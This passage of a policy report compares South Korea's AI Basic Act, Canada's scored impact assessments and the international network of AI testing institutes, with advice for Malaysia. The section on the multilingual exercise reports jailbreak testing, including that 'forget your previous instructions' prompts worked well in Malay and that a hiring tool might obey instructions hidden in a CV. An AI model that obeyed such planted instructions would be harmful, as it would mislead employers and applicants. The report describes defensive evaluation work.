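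Lee recommends that companies buying AI secure a contractual right to the developer's classification and the evidence for it. The EU requires some such agreements, but in South Korea a small buyer has to negotiate for the documents.

### An employer that builds its own tool

An employer could also build its own screening tool and use it only on its own applicants. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a similar problem at a November seminar covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026). The Act's duties fall on businesses that "provide" AI. A bank that assesses loans with its own system could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and might conclude that it need not tell applicants about the system.

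Kang claimed only that the wording leaves room to argue that such systems are exempt. The same reasoning would let a large employer avoid duties that apply to a small vendor, although an applicant rejected by either one's tool suffers the same harm. Malaysia's proposed definition of a deployer would clearly cover this employer.

The limits of the hiring field are also unclear. Lee thinks the words "such as" could extend it to promotions and staff appraisals, while Kang considers it unsettled whether the field covers personnel work other than recruitment. One of the nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August would add AI with a significant influence on job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. That bill might apply if the employer started using the screening tool to choose staff for redundancy.

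### Changing the details without changing the Act

Baker Botts describes four levels of rules: the Act, the enforcement decree, notices and guidelines. Parliament passes the Act, the government issues the decree, and the ministry writes the notices and guidelines. For instance, the Act sets duties for high-impact AI, while a guideline gives examples of hiring tools that count as high-impact. The ministry can change the guideline when products change, without a vote in parliament.

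Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the ministry missed its own June 2025 target for releasing a draft decree and released one on 8 September. The government promulgated the final decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the duties began, and amended it on 20 July to fill in details of the January amendment.

The ministry is still revising its guidelines on classification and duties and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that the test of "significant impact" depends on the reader's viewpoint and belongs in an act or a binding decree. Moving it there would make the test more predictable but harder to correct. The decree could reasonably set out the factors, with examples kept in the guidelines because they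 need frequent updating.

### The safety institute

The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the Act, which later gave it a legal basis. It provides research, evaluation and technical support for the ministry, but it cannot order a company to change a model. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists its work as classifying risks, developing a safety framework, evaluating AI and building test facilities. The institute concentrates on risks that need national attention, such as models that help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. Like its British counterpart, it would not normally test a hiring tool.

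The institute's first public evaluation, carried out with the ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, appeared on 29 December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana Essence 1.5, from the Korean company Kakao, scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Edaily describes the three models as similar in scale. But the two foreign models dated from 2024, so the result shows little about how Kanana compared with the safest models of its time.

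The institute kept its other results private until June 2026. It then decided to publish them gradually, including those for open-source models, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이, 2026). 정 (2026) reports in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that by October the institute was testing new Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the independent behaviour of agents.

The ministry told Money Today (2026) in August that governments had very rarely evaluated commercial models and published the results, and that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States. The ministry must have been counting narrowly, because the British institute had published its measurements of two open-weight models the month before. The ministry did not answer when asked whether South Korea would introduce testing before release. The Act gives South Korea's institute a secure place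 in government, but this has not yet led to a regular system of pre-deployment testing.

### Enforcement and the first year

The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. For most duties, the company is fined only if it ignores the order, but failing to give users the required notice can lead directly to a fine. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum.

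The ministry suspended both investigations and fines for at least a year, until January 2027. Lee reminds companies that the Act's duties still apply.

Many companies have asked the support desk for help in the meantime. By late September 2026, it had received 461 online enquiries, of which 212 (46%) were about transparency and 117 (25%) were about how to tell whether a system is high-impact. By December, it had handled more than 1,000 questions in all.

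On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, said it had asked the government to extend the grace period. It argues that the transparency rules are unclear and that the notice on high-impact duties is still not final. One developer quoted in 김 (2026), *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*, feared having to rebuild a system designed to provisional criteria. The same article cites a survey of 101 start-ups, presented in January, in which only 2% had a plan and were preparing. The figure dates from when the law began, so it is poor evidence of how ready start-ups are now.

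The government has not announced an extension. 박 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥* that a study group set up by the ministry has drafted changes that would clarify who counts as a developer, a business using AI or an ordinary user. The group would keep regulation to a minimum and deal with AI agents under the current law, supported by guidelines. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* that the National AI Strategy Committee had decided in November to amend existing laws before writing new ones.

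The federation has a fair point about the unfinished notice. If the ministry finishes its guidelines only in June, it could fine companies in the spring under criteria it is about to replace. But that doesn't justify suspending every duty. The ministry could start enforcing the basic duty to notify users in January, and the high-impact duties a few months after it publishes the final criteria.

### Too weak or too broad

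IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the Act's draft decree prioritized industry over regulation so heavily that the regulatory parts became largely symbolic, because it delayed the consequences and limited the law's reach. When the government opened the decree for comment in November 2025, civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). They objected in particular to the narrow range of systems subject to safety duties.

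Industry groups have the opposite complaint. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, says that the definitions cover ordinary tools and that the law requires companies to produce reports when they should instead be judged on how their systems perform. It also calls the labelling rules and compute threshold blunt. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, asked for more precise definitions and objected to the procedure for classifying high-impact systems.

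The government responds to both that it wants only the "minimum necessary regulation", with a period of guidance before any fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The study group supports this policy partly because AI use has not caused notable problems so far. This is weak evidence while the ministry's investigations are on hold, because there may be no known cases only because nobody has looked. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, warned in a November interview with 김 (2026), *AI 위험은 이제 시작*, that AI can harm even people who do not use it.

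The complaint about ordinary software is more convincing for the labeling rules than for the rules on high-impact AI. The classification test excludes a spelling checker, but a company may have to label a picture because AI changed its background. A bill from July would exempt such simple editing. For hiring, the critics who call the law weak have the stronger case. A vendor with many customers could treat a fine of 30 million won as a minor business expense, and the duty to consider applicants' rights is the weakest in the law.

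Malaysia can adopt the structure of South Korea's law without its low fines. It should also have its notices ready before the duties begin, since South Korea has spent much of the law's first year explaining what it means.

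## Canada's scored impact assessment for government systems

Canada's federal government uses a points system to assess automated decisions, whereas in South Korea vendors and officials judge case by case whether a hiring tool is high-impact. A Canadian department that wants to automate a decision answers a questionnaire, and the total score places the system in one of four levels, each with its own duties.

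The scheme covers only the government's own systems. *SCITUS* (2026), a study of how to adapt NIST's framework to Canada, reports that the last bill for a general AI law died in January 2025. In its national strategy of June 2026, the government chose narrower measures, such as privacy reform, instead of another general AI bill. A private employer that used the CV-screening tool would therefore have none of the duties described here.

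### Who runs the scheme and which decisions it covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issues the rules to departments in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and oversees departments' compliance.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers about 97 institutions. It applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final choice. The guide names AI résumé screening as an example, so a department could not exempt such a tool on the grounds that a recruiter makes the decision. Software without AI also counts if it replaces or assists human judgement. A simple keyword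 filter for résumés could therefore be covered, although it probably falls outside the EU's definition of AI.

The Directive has some large gaps. It doesn't cover the tax agency, which is exempt under its own statute, or the armed forces, which are not legally a "department". National security systems are also excluded, though the guide asks departments to follow as much of the Directive as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until somebody significantly modifies them. Upgrading what a system can do counts as a significant modification, but routine retraining of its model does not. If the foreign company replaced the model behind the screening tool with a more capable one, the department would probably need to update its assessment.

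### What each review changed

The government launched the Directive in March 2019 and made it binding on new systems a year later. The government then amended it in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

The 2023 amendments matter most for hiring. In a consultation document for that review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed several faults in its own rules, including that they left out decisions about federal employees and required departments to test data for bias but not the model. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the scope to internal services such as hiring and required departments to test the model as well.

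The government also extended the review period from six months to two years because the shorter cycle had caused practical problems. Departments struggle to comply with rules that change twice a year. But AI can change a lot in two years, and the next amendments took 26 months.

The 2025 amendments strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, including nine about the algorithm, while an earlier version had 51, with only two about the algorithm.

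### Scoring the CV-screening tool

Under the current scoring method in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and answers about safeguards add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level.

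Suppose a department uses the screening tool to rank applicants, and a recruiter reads every CV. This table shows the real maximums with invented scores for the tool.

| Risk area | Maximum | Screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 3 |
| System | 17 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 5 |
| Decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 16 |
| Data | 55 | 18 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 49 |

The department needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction, because 80% of 77 is 61.6. Suppose it has exactly 62:

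49 × 0.85 = 41.65, and 41.65 ÷ 169 = 24.6%

This puts the tool in Level I, the lowest. If the department instead answered that it has no documented process for testing its data for bias, it would lose, say, two mitigation points. That would leave it with 60 points, too few for any deduction, so the score would be 49 ÷ 169, or 29%, and the tool would move to Level II.

The department could instead keep its bias tests but let the tool reject the bottom half of applicants without anyone reading their CVs. If this change adds four risk points, the score is 53 × 0.85 ÷ 169, or 26.7%, which is also Level II. Making both changes gives 31%, still Level II.

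The duties below come from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice | Human involvement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Not required | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Not required | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
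| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | As for Level III | As for Level III | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision. The department must also keep the right to test a vendor's software and to let outsiders audit it. The 2023 text requires vendors to deliver every released version of their proprietary components. A small vendor might agree to this, but the foreign company would be unlikely to hand over its model.

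### Weaknesses in the formula

A department needs 62 mitigation points to get the 15% deduction and gets none of it with 61, which gives officials a strong reason to look for one more point. The deduction can lower a system by only one level, and only if the raw score is near the bottom of its level's range. A Level III system, for example, drops to Level II only if its raw score is between 51% and about 59%.

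A more serious problem is that the scores for all areas are added together, so even the maximum impact score can't put a system in Level III by itself. A system with that score and no points in any other area would get 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. A real system with such severe effects would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 86 in total to reach Level III. In the Australian grid, a severe harm that is at least possible gets a high rating whatever the state of the data.

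The kind of decision also has little influence on the score, accounting for at most 8 of the 169 points, whereas in the EU a system's use alone can make it high-risk. A Canadian department could therefore let the screening tool reject applicants without human involvement if the tool is rated Level I or II. The Treasury Board could fix this by setting a minimum level for certain decisions, such as Level III for tools that reject job applicants.

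The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is prudent for safeguards, since a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it is a mistake for risks. An official who did not know where the foreign company got its training data would record a lower risk than one who had checked and found a problem with the source. An unknown risk should get the highest score until somebody investigates.

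### The Secretariat's own hiring tool

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has used the questionnaire on one of its own hiring tools. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a pilot of Knockri, software that transcribes candidates' recorded interview answers and scores them for work-related behaviour. The pilot involved about 350 candidates.

The Secretariat gave the project 33 risk points and 37 mitigation points. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, so the project needed 36.8 mitigation points to get the deduction. The deduction lowered its score from 33 to 28, or 22% of the maximum, which is Level I. With one mitigation point fewer, its score would have stayed at 33, or 26%, which is Level II. The Secretariat would then have needed a published review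 by at least one expert.

At least two of the 37 points are doubtful. The Secretariat claimed one for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but gave only an estimated completion date. It claimed another for removing identifying details from personal information, but the method it describes is to keep the information for five years and then delete it. Losing either point would have moved the project to Level II.

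Some of the risk answers are also odd. The Secretariat answered "No" to whether the system uses personal information as input, although the input consists of recordings of candidates' voices. The same document elsewhere calls these recordings personal information. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* covers the same pilot. The Secretariat also expected little or no effect on candidates' economic interests, partly because the number of job openings stays the same however an employer selects people. That is true of the labour market as a whole, but selection still affects the economic interests of individual candidates.

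The Secretariat's pilot did have sensible safeguards. A human resources adviser would review every candidate, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead. The team also planned to compare the software's scores with human ratings. Level I may have been a fair rating for such a cautious trial. But the Secretariat also houses the office that runs the scheme, and if its own assessment has these faults, a busy department with less expertise will probably make similar mistakes.

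### How many assessments departments have published

Early in the scheme, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had published only one assessment and that National Defence had not done a required one. The number grew slowly, reaching 18 in spring 2024, four years after the duty began, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Departments have since added others, including one from November 2025, listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, for a system that helps assess applications to extend study permits.

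Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how many systems should have an assessment. The federal AI register seemed a possible source for that figure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a register of over 400 systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems, about 160, were in production.

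Dividing 22 assessments by 160 systems gives 14%, but this is not a compliance rate. The assessment count is more than a year older than the register. Many registered systems search documents or write summaries and may never affect a decision about anyone. The register also includes systems from the tax agency, which is exempt from the Directive, but leaves out automated systems that do not use AI, some of which need an assessment. The government assembled the register partly from published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so a system that nobody had disclosed could be missing from both lists.

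About 88 registered systems (21.4%) use personal information, and these are more likely to affect individuals. That there are only 22 assessments suggests that some are missing, but does not prove it, because a system can use personal information without helping to make an administrative decision.

The register could answer the question if each entry showed whether the Directive applies and linked to the assessment. It has fields for a system's purpose, developer, status and data, but none for its impact level. The government planned to consult the public in 2026 on an improved version, which would be a good time to add an impact level field.

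### The levels departments give themselves

Several of the published ratings are low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts employment insurance cases show a score of 30 and Level I. In *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*, the government tells applicants that an assessment found "little to no impact" from its automation tool. That rating is plausible because officers still make every decision to refuse a passport. An immigration system assessed by IRCC (2023), the immigration department, scored 52 and reached Level II. Its mitigation score of 35 was too low to qualify for the deduction.

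These few examples do not show how ratings are distributed across the government, and a low rating is not evidence of cheating, because departments may automate their easier decisions first. But a department that rates its own system Level I avoids peer review, so nobody outside the department has to check that rating. An auditor would do best to start with a random sample of Level I assessments.

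The government checks compliance through the Management Accountability Framework, its regular review of how departments are run. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, reported that the immigration department had received a perfect score on the Directive in that review and that nobody had found the department in breach. This is some evidence that its officials take the duty seriously, and the department had published more assessments than any other. But a review can confirm that a department completed its questionnaires without checking whether the answers were right.

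### What outsiders can correct

Supporters can reply that departments have to publish their answers, so outsiders can find mistakes. The Knockri assessment supports this argument, since it lists the points for each answer and the reasons for many of them, and readers can work out that one point decided the level. By contrast, a vendor's self-assessment in the EU goes into a technical file that applicants don't normally see. Canada's score is also easier to challenge than a tier under Malaysia's proposal, which has no published weights for its rating factors.

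The published assessment lets readers check how the score was calculated, but not the evidence behind the answers. The Secretariat relied on Knockri's own documents for the claim that the software works equally well for different demographic groups, and it answered "No" each time the questionnaire asked whether its information on data quality was public. Das and colleagues found a similar problem in the register, where many entries mention no risks or limitations. The entry for a system that verifies identity documents, for instance, says that the system works "when certain criteria are met" but does not list them.

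Outsiders also cannot find mistakes in an assessment that a department never publishes. When they do find one in a published assessment, only the department can change the impact level, by completing a new assessment. The Treasury Board can impose consequences for breaking the Directive, but a rejected applicant who spots an error has no direct way to make the Board act.

A supervisor with the power to change a rating would solve much of this. Malaysia's Central AI Authority could publish a scored questionnaire, let developers and deployers fill it in themselves, and recalculate a sample of the scores each year using the underlying test results. Because private vendors would object to publishing those results in full, the Authority could keep them confidential and publish the answers, the score and any correction it made.

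## Joint testing and shared standards among national institutes

An authority that checks scored assessments needs reliable test results, but two competent institutes can test the same AI model and get different scores. What is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has worked on this problem since 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Malaysia was not listed as a member in July 2026.

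### From safety institutes to measurement

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its experts first met in San Francisco that November. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, describes Germany and Italy, which had signed the founding statement in Seoul, as potential members. The US government then announced that Kenya would take the last membership place instead. Germany and Italy are still represented through the EU's seat, which the European AI Office fills.

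The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance such as how to interpret tests, and helping more countries take part. Members planned to share results "as appropriate", so each can withhold results. They also agreed that risk assessments should, among other things, be reproducible, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024).

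In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, adopted the present name and made the United Kingdom their coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, report that the change reflected a "re-focus" of priorities. Britain had already renamed its institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National (2026) later reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium had also dropped "safety" from its name, citing new goals that include innovation and adoption.

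The network's 2024 mission statement was about understanding risks and suggesting solutions. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the network's new name, is mostly about measurement, public trust and economic growth. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the director of the British institute, presents the change as a commitment to evidence. The change also narrowed the network's stated aim to one that governments with very different views on regulation can share.

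### The first trial, late 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose well-known public tests that were probably too easy for it, because they wanted to compare their methods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute published these scores:

| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, %) |
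|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it falls if an answer includes wrong material or leaves out right material.

Singapore's first mathematics score was well below the others. The three teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Correcting these problems raised Singapore's score for the same model by 6.3 points.

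The teams had planned to use different methods for reading comprehension. The Americans let the model reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, with published margins of error of only 0.3 and 0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points, and the gap is almost 19 times that. A small margin of error therefore covers only chance variation under one method, and a different method can change the score by much more.

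The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had given it worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the difference.

### The multilingual exercise, February 2025

The next exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Malay. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property. The prompts also included jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

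Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests. People at the institutes then graded the answers in languages they knew. Canada, for example, graded Cantonese and Telugu, and Singapore graded Malay.

The graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, and the models were weakest against jailbreaks. In the Japanese team's tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

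In Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning or refused, then supplied the harmful information anyway. Prompts that told them to forget their previous instructions worked notably well. A vendor that tested the CV-screening tool only in English might therefore not know that it follows instructions hidden in a Malay CV.

The institutes based each language's results on a single run and had few graders, and both models are now old. The exact percentages are therefore of little use today, but the institutes found that a safeguard can work in one language and fail in another, which is still a good reason to test in Malay.

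### The agent exercise, July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that part. The institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, this time without Malay. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a password hidden among messages the agent was supposed to post online.

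France and Kenya contributed new tasks, and six countries translated the material and graded the results. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's grading in English. One agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average, and the other about 23%.

These rates are far below those in the multilingual exercise, but they reflect both safety and competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it did not know how to use a tool, which happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. A more competent agent might therefore pass more tasks without being any more cautious, or it might complete more of the malicious ones.

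Britain led the other part, on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the British institute, the European AI Office and Australia tested two open models, changing one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped read the transcripts. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But an authority should not copy the lower limit, because the British institute later found that larger limits matter for more advanced models.

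### Why two institutes get different scores

Suppose Malaysia's planned institute and Singapore's both test the screening tool's model in Malay and get different scores. They could look for the cause by going through the test step by step.

They would start with the model itself. Two cloud companies can offer a model under the same name but run it differently. For instance, one might store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, which can make it less capable.

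Next, the institutes would compare translations. In the multilingual exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". The Malay prompt sounded more innocent, so an answer to it did not necessarily mean that a safeguard had failed. The models also sometimes switched to Indonesian or English, and the institutes would need a common rule for grading such answers.

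Institutes may also use different prompts and settings. One might tell the model to reason step by step, as the Americans did in 2024. They may also choose different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. In the cyber tests, one model became less accurate at higher temperatures while the other hardly changed, so the institutes could not assume that temperature made no difference.

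If the model acts as an agent, they would also compare its tools and check that the tools worked. The two models in the cyber tests ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but a tester who fixed the faults might have recorded a higher score.

Scores also depend on how many attempts each institute allows. If a model has a 40% chance of completing a task on each attempt, an institute that reports the average success rate should expect a score of 40%, while one that allows five independent attempts and requires only one success should expect 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

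Scores also depend on who grades the answers. Many institutes use a second AI model as a judge because it is cheap and fast. In the Japanese part of the multilingual exercise, human graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable. The AI judge caught 41 of these and missed 40, so the model scored 80% with human graders and 90% with the judge. The Japanese team thought the judge showed promise for screening because it never rejected an answer that people accepted. But it would be a poor screen, because nobody would review the bad answers it missed.

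The disagreement was smaller in Malay, at no more than 5%. Agents were harder to grade, and the two AI judges' grades in the 2025 exercise differed from people's about 23% and 28% of the time. In one case, the judges classified a task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money out of stolen accounts.

### The July 2026 best-practice document

Members of the network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside testers who use existing tests that software can grade, and it addresses most of the causes above.

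Testers should begin by writing down what they want to measure and why. In hiring, for example, a company may care more about recall (finding all the suitable candidates) or precision (shortlisting only suitable ones). Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are suitable. Tool A shortlists 40 people, including 18 of the suitable ones, for 90% recall and 45% precision. Tool B shortlists 12, including 10 suitable ones, for 50% recall and 83% precision. Two institutes could therefore test both tools correctly and still disagree about which is better, if one prioritizes recall and the other precision.

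The members recommend always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. Testers should also keep prompts the same when comparing models under identical conditions, but may need to adapt them to each model when looking for the best it can do.

Testers who adapt prompts should do so on separate questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may suit only the questions in the final test. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions but 4.5 with 125. A small authority could lose less precision by testing with standard instructions and keeping more questions for the final score.

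Testers should also compare an AI judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the company hosting it, all settings and whether safeguards were on. With these records, another institute could find an error like Singapore's in 2024 without guessing.

The document does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or how to interpret results. An authority most needs help with interpretation, because it has to decide whether a system's score is good enough for use in hiring. The network had made interpreting tests one of its priorities in 2024.

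Some members have published their own advice on related problems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions a Singaporean paper on testing whole systems instead of models, which would suit the screening tool. A French paper advises testers with few resources to decide first which results would change their next step, and to start with a light test. The network plans to work on guidance for agents next.

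### What each kind of cooperation costs

#### Sharing methods

This is the cheapest kind of cooperation. Malaysia can use the best-practice document and testing software such as Britain's Inspect without being a member, because both are public. The main cost is employing a few skilled staff.

#### Running tests together

Joint tests take more work, mostly by people who know the language. In the agent exercise, two agents each attempted 156 tasks, which left 312 records to grade for each language. If each record took 15 minutes, one person would need 78 hours, or about two weeks, not counting translation or a second opinion.

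A newcomer could start with a small role in a joint test. Kenya supplied ten fraud tasks and graded the Kiswahili results, while Singapore ran the models. Malaysia could do the same for Malay. It could also borrow staff, as Australia did in the multilingual exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency.

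#### Adopting common standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI in an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and regular review. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. Related standards include ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessments and ISO/IEC 42006 on the auditors.

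A certificate shows that the vendor of the screening tool has a system for finding and correcting problems, but not that the tool scores career breaks fairly. Malaysia's Authority could accept the certificate as evidence of good management and still require the paired-CV test.

An authority needs few resources to adopt a finished standard, but to influence the next one it has to send experts to meetings for years. Companies pay for the certification audits, which may be expensive for a small vendor. It would be better to accept certification as one way of meeting the management requirements than to make it compulsory.

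#### Recognising each other's results

Under mutual recognition, an authority accepts a foreign test result without repeating the test. This could save vendors the most money, but it is the hardest arrangement to set up. The authority must check that the foreign testers are competent, and it must answer to its own public if they are wrong.

The network has no system that obliges members to accept one another's findings. Its mission statement provides only for sharing results, and its 2026 document is advice to testers. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, members had not agreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, according to UK AISI, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's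 o1 before release. This joint testing did not commit either country to accept a test that the other had done alone.

Recognition exists in more limited forms. Auditors' certificates for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 can count abroad through international accreditation agreements. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act also lets assessment bodies in other countries do the work of notified bodies, if their country has an agreement with the EU. Neither arrangement makes one institute's test of a model valid in another country.

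Malaysia has experience of mutual recognition in IT security through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept each other's security certificates for IT products up to a certain level. The arrangement works because members use a common method and check each other's certification schemes. AI testing is not ready for similar recognition because its methods still change too often.

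In the meantime, the Authority could accept a foreign test report as evidence if it came with full logs and settings, then repeat a small part of the test. For the screening tool, it might rerun 200 pairs of CVs in Malay. If the results matched, the vendor would not have to pay for a second full test.

### Routes for a newcomer

Malaysia could ask to join the network, but the mission statement contains no procedure for admitting members, and the membership has stayed at ten since 2024. Germany and Italy did not get their own seats even though they had signed the founding statement. Singapore has had to do the Malay-language work so far, so Malaysia's best argument is probably that it could offer more graders and better knowledge of how Malaysians write.

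Malaysia has a stronger position in Southeast Asia. At its Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025, ASEAN adopted a declaration establishing an AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported in January that the region's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and that Kuala Lumpur would host the secretariat. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), the network is meant to promote best practice, research and training, and to work with industry and ASEAN's formal dialogue partners.

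Those partners include Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is an ASEAN member, so eight of the ten members of the international network already have a formal connection to the regional one. Malaysia could use these connections to get training and take part in joint tests before it joins the international network. A shared set of test questions in Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese would be a useful first project, since each country could write and grade its own part.

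The Authority could also use the International AI Safety Report, which is free, when it revises its list of harms. The report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what advanced AI can do, its risks and where experts disagree. Britain coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The Authority would still need its own tests, because a general review cannot show whether a particular hiring tool is fair.

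Britain has also announced that it will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to pursue a political agreement called the "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The proposal covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure of incidents at foreign companies would probably be the most useful part for Malaysia. But the compact is only a proposal, and Malaysia, which is not a G20 member, would need an invitation to the talks or a way to join later.

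### Whether cooperation survives political disagreement

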